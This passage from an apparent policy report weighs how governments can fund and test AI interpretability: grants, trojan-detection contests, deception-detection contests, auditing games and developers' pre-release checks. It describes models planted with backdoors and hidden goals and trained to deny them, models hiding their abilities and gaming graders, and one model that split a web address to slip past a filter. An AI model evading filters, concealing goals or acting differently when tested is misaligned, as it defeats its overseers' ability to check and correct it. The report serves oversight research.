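GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, also describes the selection process. A university submits a five-page abstract on one challenge. The programme's Governing Council invites some teams to present at a "Pitch Day", then chooses the winners. Riverside Research, which administers the process, negotiates the contracts. Twelve months later, each team demonstrates its results to the Council. Teams should release their work under a permissive open-source licence so that other researchers and companies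 can use it.

Two of the rules may exclude good interpretability research. Each university can submit only one abstract per cycle, so one with three strong groups must choose among them, while one with no experience in the field can still enter. This spreads opportunities widely but does not necessarily direct money to the best projects. Team leaders must also be US citizens or permanent residents, and other foreign researchers need approval to take part. A national-security agency has obvious reasons for this restriction, but it shrinks an already small pool of specialists.

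### The second cycle and the renamed standards centre

DARPA planned to revise the challenges every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* shows that it replaced the original 15 with nine for the second cycle. The two interpretability challenges are now to predict a failure and to establish what caused it. DARPA also added a fourth area, AI assurance. This area includes the challenge on scientific discovery, which was previously under interpretability, and a new one on keeping the case for trusting a system up to date as conditions change.

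The change in emphasis of DARPA's challenges is more informative than their number. One broad challenge can attract as many projects as several narrow ones, so the number is a poor guide to how much interpretability research DARPA will fund. Both of the new interpretability challenges concern failures, and a team might meet either without examining a model's internals. A method that finds the cause of a failure afterwards would also do little to show that a model has no hidden goal. However, a separate area for assurance gives some researchers a reason to ask what evidence would justify relying on a system, a question that a better probe or a larger dictionary of features would not answer alone.

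The standards centre also has a new name, although some DARPA and NSF pages still call it CAISI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its current tasks. The US government has been changing its terms more widely. *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), a NASA page updated in November 2026, attributes the agency's adoption of the term "super intelligence" to an executive order of September 29, 2026.

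The centre's tasks affect what it could do with a useful result. The EPA could use its scrubber research to defend its own rules. CAISI writes guidelines, helps industry develop voluntary standards and tests models under voluntary agreements. One of its tasks is to oppose foreign regulations that it considers burdensome to American technology. If an AI Forge team developed a reliable detector for hidden goals, CAISI could recommend it to developers but could not require them to use it.

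AI Forge has no results yet. In August 2026 its website listed no active projects or published outcomes, and DARPA does not appear to have announced an award by early December.

### Whether public research is too slow

A programme that takes years may finish after the models it studied have gone out of use. DARPA began planning XAI in 2015 and finished the programme in 2021, by which time large language models had begun to displace the systems it was designed for. AI Forge is meant to be faster, but its first call for projects came about a year after the Action Plan. A twelve-month project starting in January 2027 would end two and a half years after the plan. AI Forge's programme manager acknowledges in the presentation *Frontier AI for National Security* (Marge, 2026) that companies now release models more often than once a year.

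Under Marge, the programme runs in six-month cycles instead of the usual multi-year procurement, so that new challenges can reflect new models and a university that fails in one cycle can try again in the next. This helps with choosing topics but does not speed up the research. A team with only a year may choose a problem that will yield an impressive demonstration in time, and avoid the slower work of measuring how often its method fails. Frequent revisions also leave little time to learn from results. DARPA reorganised the challenges before it had any results from the first cycle.

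Slow public programmes are better suited to developing methods and shared equipment than to examining the latest model. A study of one model's features loses much of its value when the developer replaces that model, whereas a better measure of faithfulness, a set of models with planted flaws, or a service for running experiments can be useful for several generations of models. A regulator that must decide within weeks whether a particular model is safe will need its own staff or the developer's to examine it.

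### Whether the funder's mission distorts the research

DARPA funded the XAI programme to produce explanations that would help analysts and operators, so the teams measured trust and performance. They did this well, but a regulator who wants to know whether an AI model is concealing a goal needs a different measurement. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of incentives suggests that testing the teams on trust and performance gave them little reason to improve faithfulness for its own sake.

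AI Forge could repeat this in a new form. Its researchers will work on problems that companies and defence agencies chose together, and DARPA tells companies that taking part will let them help shape the infrastructure for verifying the next generation of AI systems. Companies know more than anyone about how their models fail, so excluding them would waste that knowledge. But if they also influence the tests they must later pass, they may favour tests that their models already pass.

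Defenders of mission programmes can reply that a military user has strong reasons to want the truth about an AI agent it relies on in combat. It will suffer if the agent pursues the wrong goal, and it will want evidence that holds up against an enemy's attempts at deception. DARPA's challenges on enclosing untrustworthy agents and detecting poisoned training data would be just as useful to a civilian regulator. A mission also gives researchers a real decision to inform, which an academic grant may not.

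This reply is more convincing about hidden flaws than about harm to the public. A defence agency wants a weapon or an intelligence tool to obey its operators, but a safety claim may also have to cover what the operators do with it. AISI's two questions start from the danger to collective security, so they fit a public safety case more directly. Funding several programmes with different missions reduces the chance that all of them neglect the same problem.

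### Dependence on developers for access

Academic researchers, like outside suppliers of tools, need a developer's permission to examine its private model. The Alignment Project and AI Forge both offer credits for querying commercial models, but these do not by themselves include white-box access, which would let researchers examine a model's weights and activations. DARPA promises universities access to frontier-scale computing and models, but does not specify whether this includes the weights or activations. Without them, a team could work on AI Forge's black-box challenge but could not test its causal methods on the models that matter most.

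A developer that controls access can refuse it to a researcher who finds embarrassing flaws, or grant it only for topics the developer likes. Researchers who expect to need access again may become cautious about what they publish.

Governments can reduce this dependence without a new law. Researchers can develop a method on open models, using a service such as the National Deep Inference Fabric, and then hand it to someone with access to a private model. AISI, for example, advertises priority access to leading models for its own staff, who could test grant-holders' methods on them if the developers agreed. Open-source licences also help, because a developer can try a published method without negotiating for it. DARPA hopes companies will invest in these lines of research once universities have shown that they work.

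Under all of these arrangements, researchers can run the final test only if the developer agrees. More grant money would not change that, because a developer that fears what outsiders might find may still refuse to open its model. A legal duty to give qualified researchers white-box access would make each grant more useful, but it would accomplish little without public money to pay the researchers. The two policies therefore depend on each other, as they did with scrubbers.

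### What would have happened without the grants

A funder can count the papers and tools its grants have paid for, but cannot observe how many would have existed anyway, partly because funders choose strong applicants, who are also the most likely to find money elsewhere. Without an Alignment Project grant, an interpretability researcher might have worked on the same idea at Anthropic or taken money from one of the project's philanthropic backers. The companies that contributed to the project might otherwise have funded some of the same researchers directly. Such crowding out would not shorten the list of funded projects.

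Interpretability grew while public programmes were expanding, but this trend does not show how much the programmes contributed, because models were also becoming more capable and companies were hiring more researchers. Taylor and colleagues could compare fifteen years of public research on sulphur dioxide with what followed the 1970 law. The programmes for frontier models are too new, and too closely tied to private research, for a similar comparison.

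If DARPA is right that the market neglects AI Forge's problems, the programme should lead to a good deal of research that would not otherwise happen. DARPA is less likely to be right about the programme's challenge on causal interpretability, since Anthropic already funds its own research on this. Neglect is more likely for work that gives no company an advantage, such as an independent comparison of how often different developers' detectors fail.

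Funders could estimate the effect of their grants by following the applicants they rejected. Suppose AISI ranked its applications and compared the 20 projects just above the cut-off with the 20 just below it. The two groups would be of similar quality, so a difference in later results would probably be due to the grants. If 12 of the funded projects produced a working method, and 8 of the rejected projects did so with other funding, the grants added about 4. At £450,000 each, the 20 grants would cost £9 million, which is £750,000 for each working method AISI funded, but £2.25 million for each one that would not otherwise have existed.

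Even this comparison would overstate the grants' effect if the funded teams hired researchers away from the rejected ones, because the rejected teams would then do worse than they would have with no programme. It would understate the effect if the rejected teams used open-source tools that the funded teams had released. The result would also apply only to projects near the cut-off, and the best projects might have gone ahead without AISI's money.

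The comparison also needs a sensible test of whether a method works, rather than a count of papers. AISI or DARPA could run both groups' methods on the same set of models with planted flaws and record how many flaws each method missed and how many false alarms it raised.

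## What prizes, competitions and purchase commitments have produced

A set of models with planted flaws could also be the basis for a prize. Prizes and purchase commitments need a result that a judge can check, and an organiser who planted the flaws can mark every entry against the right answer. Contests built this way have produced detectors that do very well on the flaws in the test, but some do much worse when the flaws change.

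### Detecting a flaw without understanding it

Most of these contests have used trojans, which are planted behaviours that a trigger sets off, as in the poisoned image classifiers of DARPA's explainable AI programme. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 contest with prize money from Open Philanthropy. The organisers trained thousands of small image classifiers, many with trojans, and 70 teams submitted entries.

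The organisers scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen flawed model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%. Another task was to locate the trigger in the picture. The organisers scored each answer by dividing its overlap with the true trigger by the total area the two covered.

| Task | Measure | Best standard method | Winner |
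|---|---|---|---|
| Tell whether a model has a trojan | AUROC | 73.7% | 99.98% |
| Name the wrong answer it causes | Accuracy | 55.7% | 98.6% |
| Locate the trigger | Overlap | 6.6% | 28.4% |
| Detect trojans designed to evade detectors | AUROC | 60.3% | 100% |

A team called Exness won the first task by training a simple classifier on summary statistics of each layer's weights. The classifier ranked the models almost perfectly but did not explain how any trojan worked. The statistics may partly reflect how the organisers planted the trojans, in which case they would be of little use against a flaw that arose differently.

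In one track, entrants had to plant trojans that evaded a set of detectors. The organisers mistakenly gave credit for pushing a detector's AUROC below 50%, which they had not foreseen would be a problem because reversing the answers of a detector that scores 30% produces one that scores 70%. The best entries were still harder to detect than standard trojans.

A second contest, in 2023, used language models. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in each model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. They revealed all the outputs and 200 of the triggers, and asked entrants to find the other 800. Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), whose team won one of the two trojan tracks, report in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* that the leading teams produced almost all the harmful outputs, but with inputs other than the planted triggers. On a measure of similarity to the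 planted triggers, random text scored about 14–16% and no team scored more than 17%. Finding such an input proves that a model can misbehave, but a developer who trained the model to ignore that input might leave the planted trigger working.

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) tested understanding more directly. The organizers used an image classifier with 16 trojans and told entrants about 12. Entrants produced pictures or captions meant to reveal each trigger, and 100 people tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best earlier method had reached 49%, and Yun's team beat that record. Yun's team and another entrant, Angus Nicolson, also each identified all four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant).

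The entries did much better on objects than on textures. When people saw pictures from the second-placed entry, 92% recognised a clownfish but only 5% recognised elephant skin. Those figures come from *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US government programme whose researchers made that entry.

### How detectors cope with different flaws

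That programme, TrojAI, began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It combined push funding from IARPA for selected research teams with a contest that anyone could enter. Teams submitted their detectors as programs, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen and maintained a public leaderboard. The rounds started with image classifiers and later covered malware detection, simulated agents and language models.

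In a 2024 round on language models, four teams achieved a perfect AUROC on a test where every trojan worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers tried the same detectors on models with less reliable trojans, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. They had only 12 such models, so these scores are imprecise. In an earlier round on question-answering models, less reliable trojans lowered the typical detector's AUROC by less than five percentage points.

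Reese and colleagues also describe attempts to study trojans by examining models' internals. One group trained sparse autoencoders on a clean model and a poisoned one, hoping to find features that only the trigger activated. The two models' features differed, but they also differed on text without the trigger, so the group could not conclude that it had found the trojan.

Linear probes worked better, with a median AUROC of 99.3% for the best probe across the trojans tested. The result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the trojan. The average was 99.8% if the unwanted response always came straight after the trigger in training, and 86.5% if it could come anywhere later. The researchers also trained the probes on labelled examples of the trojan in action, which an auditor searching for an unknown flaw would not have.

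Detectors often fitted the details of one round too closely, and changes in training settings such as the learning rate could make them less accurate. NIST warns on its leaderboard that a score on one dataset does not indicate a detector's general quality. Some clean models had learned shortcuts from their data, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker could exploit much like a trojan. Detectors sometimes flagged these models, and the scoring counted that as a false alarm even when the weakness was real.

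### The 2026 contests

The philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences backed a contest on detecting deception, a problem closer to that of hidden goals. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* explains that the blinded design is meant to force teams to reveal deceptive behaviour they did not know about in advance. Nine red teams created transcripts in which language models lied or told the truth. A statement counted as a lie if the model believed it was false. The red teams judged what a model believed from the answers it gave consistently when it was under no pressure to lie. Some models lied because of their instructions, while others could have learned to lie in training.

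The teams building detectors could use transcripts and white-box access through the shared computing service at Northeastern University. According to the contest's website, Cadenza Labs' *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), the organisers would rank detectors by average AUROC on unseen datasets and award $50,000 in prizes. EleutherAI, a research group that took part, counted 19 competing teams. The deadline was July 26 and the organisers planned an awards event for August 25, but the website does not name the winners.

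A software error may also have spoiled part of the contest. The organisers wanted to measure how much white-box access improves detection over transcripts alone. They corrected the starter software on July 22. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), it is unclear whether the official tests on one family of models included the extra weights that had changed the models' behaviour. If not, the white-box detectors were run on the wrong models.

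*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives separate evidence that access helps. With 100 training transcripts, detectors given only a model's replies reached an average AUROC of about 70%, while those also given its output probabilities and activations reached 92%. With 3,000 transcripts, the figures were 86% and 98%. Access therefore helped more when training examples were scarce, as they are for real deception.

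Another contest, the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, uses errors that nobody planted. Entrants study language models that competed in a mathematics contest for AI, and must tell whether a model solved a given problem robustly or relied on a misleading pattern. The organisers establish the answer by varying the problems and checking whether the model still succeeds, then score entries by accuracy. Submissions closed in October, and the organisers planned a workshop on the competition for December 11, 2026.

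Martian, an AI company, set up a $1 million prize for explanations of how models write code, a subject it chose because people can test code by running it. It asks for work that is causal, useful to engineers, general and applicable to frontier models. Martian planted no flaws for entrants to find and set no single test, so judges would have to weigh these qualities much as a grant-maker does. Some of the money was for grants. Martian does not appear to have announced any winners by early December.

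Apart from Martian's, these prizes were small. The image-classifier contest offered $4,000, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences also offered research grants of $300,000 to $1 million, according to *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*. Even the smallest grant was six times Schmidt's whole prize pool. Many entrants probably took part for the research or the recognition. We can therefore learn more from the contests about how to test interpretability tools than about how much research a large prize would attract.

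### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran a much larger contest in a field where judges can check many results by running a program. Its AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. Forty-two teams competed for places in the final, and DARPA (2024) awarded the top seven $2 million each. The final, in August 2025, offered another $8.5 million. Team Atlanta, with members from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the first prize of $4 million.

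The systems in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found 54 of 63 planted software flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to the agency's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A year earlier, the semifinalists had found 37% and repaired 25%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 repairs for such flaws. All seven teams agreed to release their systems as open-source software. DARPA and its partner agency added $1.4 million to help the teams put the technology to use.

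Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) describe the scoring in *SoK*. A system earned up to two points for proving that a flaw existed, which it did by submitting an input that made the program crash or misbehave. It earned up to six for a repair, which the organisers tested against the inputs found by all the teams. Slow answers lost up to half their value. A system also lost 6% of its score on a challenge if half its submissions were wrong, and 13% if 60% were wrong.

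The organisers revised these rules during the competition. In the semifinal, a system could submit a repair only for a flaw it had found itself, which penalised systems that were better at repairing flaws than finding them. Before the final, three unscored rounds let the organisers and teams find faults in their software. A similar rehearsal might have exposed the error in the lie-detection contest earlier.

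We can't credit the prize with all of the improvement. Language models became better at programming between the two rounds, and the challenges changed. Much of the support also came before the final, when the finalists received $2 million each, along with $135,000 in computing and AI credits. Still, the contest produced tools that others can use and an estimate of how many flaws those tools miss.

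Governments could apply part of this design to interpretability immediately by paying researchers who find hidden triggers in real models. A judge can check such a claim by entering the trigger and seeing what the model does. But a detector that finds nothing might have missed something, in AI as in software. DARPA knew that the finalists had collectively missed nine of the flaws only because its organisers had planted them.

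### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

The main objection to these contests is that hidden goals planted by researchers might look quite different inside a model from those that arise in ordinary training. The TrojAI results make this a serious worry, since even a change in where the unwanted response appeared during training affected the probes. DARPA's organisers could model most of their planted flaws on past security flaws, but interpretability researchers have no comparable record of confirmed hidden goals that arose naturally.

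Casper and colleagues accept that many real flaws will not resemble trojans, and call their benchmark a basic sanity check. Their defence is that the organisers know the triggers, so they can tell whether an interpretation is correct. With a natural flaw, the organisers might accept a convincing but false explanation.

Both arguments are sound, but one applies when a detector fails and the other when it passes. If a detector fails on planted flaws, there is little reason to trust it elsewhere. For example, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team at AISI and its partners could not reliably identify models trained to hide their abilities. A pass is weaker evidence, but it still has some value. Suppose a detector misses 5% of planted flaws and 50% of natural hidden goals that don't resemble them. If a reviewer thinks half of natural hidden goals resemble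 the planted flaws, the detector would miss 27.5% of natural hidden goals overall. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, a clean result would then lower the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to about 3%, compared with 0.6% if all natural hidden goals resembled the planted flaws.

Organisers can reduce the difference by using many independent red teams and by adding natural errors whose causes they can confirm, as the Fields Model Initiative does. They should also include deception that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 94% for probes on models with planted hidden goals, but its evaluation kept only lies where the model's written reasoning revealed the goal.

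### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

The best-known purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to help buy them for poor countries through Gavi, an international vaccine alliance. Manufacturers had to meet a published specification and promise to supply the vaccine for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the donors' fund paid them an extra $3.50 for each early dose.

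Each company could claim a share of the fund in proportion to the supply it promised. The target was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million could earn up to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. It received the money only as countries asked for the vaccine and Gavi bought it, so meeting the specification did not guarantee any payment.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder report in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020) that a commitment to buy pneumococcal vaccine for poor countries had resulted in three vaccines, and that more than 150 million children had received one. Coverage in poor countries also caught up with the rest of the world faster than it did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment. The pneumococcal and rotavirus vaccines differ in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the commitment.

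The first two suppliers, GSK and Pfizer, had largely developed their vaccines before the scheme began, because they could sell them in rich countries. The scheme is therefore better evidence that a purchase commitment can expand supply than that it can cause an invention. Interpretability researchers need a commitment that causes invention, because a reliable detector for hidden goals does not exist yet.

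### A purchase commitment for interpretability

A government or group of governments, perhaps with contributions from frontier developers, could buy the right for regulators, developers and auditors to use a detector. The buyer could pay one sum when the detector first passed the test and a yearly fee for as long as it kept passing on new models. Paying for each use, as Gavi paid for each dose, would work badly for interpretability because there are so few frontier developers. A binding contract would help persuade researchers that the money would still be available years later.

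The test would need limits on both kinds of error. Suppose the buyer wants to be 95% confident that a detector misses no more than 5% of hidden goals and raises false alarms on no more than 1% of clean models. If the detector makes no mistakes at all, the number of models needed, *n*, is the smallest that satisfies:

(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Here *r* is the highest acceptable error rate. The test would need 59 flawed models and 299 clean ones, and more if the buyer allowed the detector any mistakes. Variants of the same base model would give less assurance than the same number of unrelated models, because a detector might succeed or fail on all of them for the same reason.

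Such a test would be expensive. Cadenza Labs' *Red Team* offered each group up to $25,000, plus computing, to create one dataset of lies. If all nine groups in the final contest received the full amount, the organisers spent $225,000 on them, over four times the prize pool. Reese and colleagues also report that careful test models became harder to produce as the models grew larger. A government might therefore have to spend heavily on the test before it could promise to buy anything.

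As with a prize, the payment would have to cover failed attempts. If an attempt costs $20 million and one in five succeeds, the payment must be at least $100 million. The buyer might offer that total as $40 million for the first pass and $15 million a year for four years. But if a detector had only an 80% chance of passing each yearly test, and payments stopped when it failed, the offer would be worth about $75 million on average. To bring the average back to $100 million, the yearly fee would have to be slightly more than $25 million.

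To prevent gaming, the buyer should keep the test models secret, limit the number of attempts and bring in new red teams each year. Some of the clean models should get as much extra training as the flawed ones, so that a detector can't pass just by identifying which models were altered. Independent researchers should also examine why a winning detector works. A rule published in advance should let the buyer refuse payment if the detector relies on traces left by planting the flaws, as the weight statistics in the 2022 contest may have done.

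### Using a prize test in regulation

In *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*, Watney (2023) told Congress that the standards a government can set depend on what is technically feasible. He recommended public tests like NIST's test of face-recognition systems, whose published rankings encourage companies to improve. A prize test for interpretability could likewise show a regulator what is feasible. If the best detector missed 30% of planted flaws, a law allowing only 5% might be impossible to meet, but developers could hardly claim that if several detectors had already met the 5% limit. Reese and colleagues similarly recommend that a certification body or a dedicated testing team examine models before organisations use them in critical systems.

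The regulator could not adopt a contest's scoring unchanged. Suppose a detector ranks 90% of flawed models above every clean one but cannot distinguish the other 10% from clean models. Its AUROC of 95% might win a contest, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it misses about one flawed model in ten, and those may be the ones whose flaws are best hidden. The regulator would need the miss rate at a stated false-alarm rate, measured separately for each kind of flaw.

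It would also have to deal with developers that have a reason to evade the test, because a developer awaiting permission wants its model to pass, unlike prize entrants, who want their detectors to find flaws. Prizes often require detectors to be open source. A regulator that did the same would let outsiders check the method, but would also let developers train their models against the detectors. The regulator could publish the general method and its error rates while keeping some detectors and test models secret.

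## Whether interpretability tools can support a safety claim today

A requirement to show that a model has no hidden goal is workable only if someone can show it. Most prize contests test detectors on one known kind of flaw, but a regulator would also want to know whether auditors can find a flaw without being told what to look for. Auditing games test this by having one team hide a flaw in a model and other people or AI agents try to find it. Auditors have often succeeded, but tools that look inside the model have usually helped them less than better ways of questioning it.

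### The March 2025 auditing game

Anthropic ran the best-known game in March 2025. Its researchers gave a small model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a hidden goal of scoring well with reward models, the automated graders that rate a model's answers during training. They trained it partly on invented documents about biases that reward models supposedly had, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. The model learned to exploit these biases, including some it had never practised on. The researchers then trained it not to admit why it did this.

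Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about the goal. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, but also searched the training data and tried to trick the model into revealing its goal. The game therefore shows that auditors with full access can find a carefully hidden goal, but not how much interpretability contributed. A team could have learned a lot just by searching the training data for documents about reward models. One team's failure is also weak evidence that access made the difference. Anthropic could not repeat the game with the same people once they knew the answer.

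AISI's later game, with models that hid their abilities, went worse for the auditors.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

In the same month, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe trained directly on a language model's activations did this almost perfectly, even for kinds of prompt missing from its training examples. Classifiers that could use only the autoencoder's features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar prompts.

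A sparse autoencoder's dictionary isn't tailored to any particular task, and the autoencoder loses some information when it reconstructs the activations. A probe has the advantage of learning from labelled examples of exactly what the researcher wants to detect. That advantage disappears when there are no labelled examples, so sparse autoencoders could still be useful for finding flaws that nobody had thought of.

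The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders. Later in 2025 it adopted what it called a pragmatic approach, in which researchers pick a safety problem on which they can measure progress, try the simplest method first, and no longer treat fully explaining how the model works as their main aim.

### Fifty-six models with planted flaws

AI agents can play an auditing game many times, because each run starts with no memory of the last. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 flaws. Some flatter users, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some cheat on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results. The researchers also trained every version not to admit its flaw.

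An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, questioned each version and then submitted ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each version and each tool.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. With this tool, a helper model wrote many different openings, and the flawed model continued them as plain text, outside the chat format in which it had learned to hide its flaw. Two similar tools made the flawed model write the user's next message (53.2%) or continue an answer that someone else had started (51.6%). When the agent had to write the openings itself, all three tools did slightly worse than chat.

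The researchers also tried five white-box tools. The tools' average effect depended on how the researchers had planted the flaw and how they had trained the model to hide it.

| How researchers planted the flaw | How they taught the model to hide it | Change in success with a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the flaw | Examples of not confessing | +6.7 points |
| Sample conversations | Examples of not confessing | Less than 1 point |
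| Documents describing the flaw | The same, plus penalties for confessing | −3.5 points |
| Sample conversations | The same, plus penalties for confessing | −3.8 points |

In the last group, the hardest, no tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 points.

Sparse autoencoders added little overall but helped in some cases. One group of models argued against regulating AI whenever a user asked about specific laws. For one of these models, the agent found the flaw in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight when it also had a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder turned up features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Two of the black-box tools did better still, with 15 out of 16.

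Another white-box tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest. The agent's success rate fell to 22.3%, because the altered models often reported faults they did not have and the agent wasted time on them. A regulator who treated such reports as evidence could reject a safe model.

Some of these failures may reflect the agent's limits. In the models that cheated on coding problems, the sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable agent might have followed up on those features.

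A safety claim needs a much better search than this. The reviewer in the earlier example thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal. If an audit finds 58% of hidden goals and raises false alarms on 1% of clean models, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5%. In the hardest group, the average success rate was 22%, which would lower it only to about 8%. The 1% is an assumption, because every model in *AuditBench* had a flaw and the false alarm rate on clean models could not be measured.

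### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviour that arose in ordinary training. They collected surprising responses from language models, then edited the prompts to find out what caused the responses.

Google's Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min". When researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused most of the errors.

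The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Sometimes the model could use one of three tools that read activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), or a natural-language autoencoder (which turns an activation into a short description in words). All three had helped auditors in earlier games.

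None of the tools improved the predictions, and replacing Claude with models from OpenAI and Google made no difference. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools, without success. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit statement of the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

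Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools did better in the games because a planted flaw tends to show up in the activations as something out of place. For example, if a model is keeping a secret word, an auditor can look for a concept that is active but absent from the prompt. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, so nothing in the activations stands out.

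This is a serious warning about results from planted flaws, but it does not show that the tools would miss a natural hidden goal. Most of the behaviours were mistakes and oddities, whereas a hidden goal might well look out of place. The researchers also had to stop the predictor from altering activations, because that would have come close to running the experiment it was meant to predict, yet such interventions are often the most convincing part of interpretability research.

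The experiment also shows that a regulator shouldn't ask for interpretability to find out what caused a particular response, as with a refused loan. Changing the input and running the model again is cheaper and more reliable than reading its activations. A full investigation by editing prompts cost $1 to $2.

### What Anthropic checks before release

Anthropic now uses interpretability routinely before it releases a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model released in June, describes a search in several stages. Researchers trained probes for problems they had listed in advance, including dishonesty and awareness of being tested. They ran the probes on every transcript during most of post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Another Claude model sorted the transcripts with the highest scores, and people read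 the worst. An AI agent then used a natural-language autoencoder to look for places where the model's activations did not match its stated reasoning.

In one test, Mythos 5 was told not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split the web address into fragments that the filter would not recognise. The natural-language autoencoder described this as a trick to get past the filter. This is useful evidence that the model represented its action as evasion, though a reader could have guessed this from the command alone.

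The most thorough investigation concerned "grader awareness". On some coding tasks, the natural-language autoencoder's output suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would judge its work, even though the model did not mention a grader. Probes gave similar results. When the researchers suppressed the relevant activations, the model became less likely to flag small decisions as judgement calls or to announce that it had followed instructions. Its scores from the graders also fell. As with the swapped Texas features, this intervention provides much stronger evidence than a description alone. The effects were mainly on style, and Anthropic concluded that they were no cause for concern about the model's alignment. However, the researchers studied a different version of the model from the one Anthropic released.

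The researchers also tried to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders and failed. Either the autoencoders had not learned the relevant features or the researchers could not recognise them.

Anthropic says it does not treat the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions as "reliable readouts" of what the model is thinking, because they can contain made-up claims. Even an accurate description shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, and the model may not be acting on that idea.

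### How the evidence fits into a safety argument

The clearest use of interpretability in Anthropic's safety arguments is to check whether behavioural tests can be trusted. In an early 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed exploratory interpretability among its reasons for thinking that the model being assessed could not undermine the assessment. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview described an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test. The model became somewhat more willing to help with misuse, but its tendency to deceive or seek power changed little.

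The method might have exposed a model that behaved well only because it recognised the tests, but Anthropic had no direct evidence that it would. Anthropic relied more on records of its staff using the model for real work, where there was no test to recognise.

The measurements are also uncertain. Researchers used probes, the natural-language autoencoder and direct questions to the model to check whether Mythos 5 recognised when it was being tested. All three methods suggested that it often did, but they frequently disagreed about which transcripts showed this. They may have picked up different kinds of awareness, or some may be inaccurate.

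By November, test awareness had become a bigger problem. In 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools found signs that it had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not estimate how much test awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reviewer can't tell how far to discount the test results.

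Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer can combine evidence that would not be enough alone. It claims that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects most of what they do. The company offers four reasons: its experience with earlier models, its attempts to produce misaligned models on purpose, its review of how it trained these models, and its alignment assessment. It judges that each reason alone would support only a rating of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

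This works only if the four kinds of evidence do not fail together. A model that hid its goals well enough to pass the alignment assessment might also have shown no warning signs during training. Interpretability could be valuable even with a high error rate, because it might fail for different reasons from a behavioural test. Nobody has yet measured how often interpretability and behavioural tests miss the same flaws.

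### A missed model and an incident

Anthropic also tests its audits on models that it has deliberately misaligned. In one exercise, a person working with an AI agent correctly identified three models trained to undermine the company and cleared two harmless ones. With only three misaligned models in the test, the miss rate could still be as high as 63%, according to the formula used earlier to size a purchase-commitment test.

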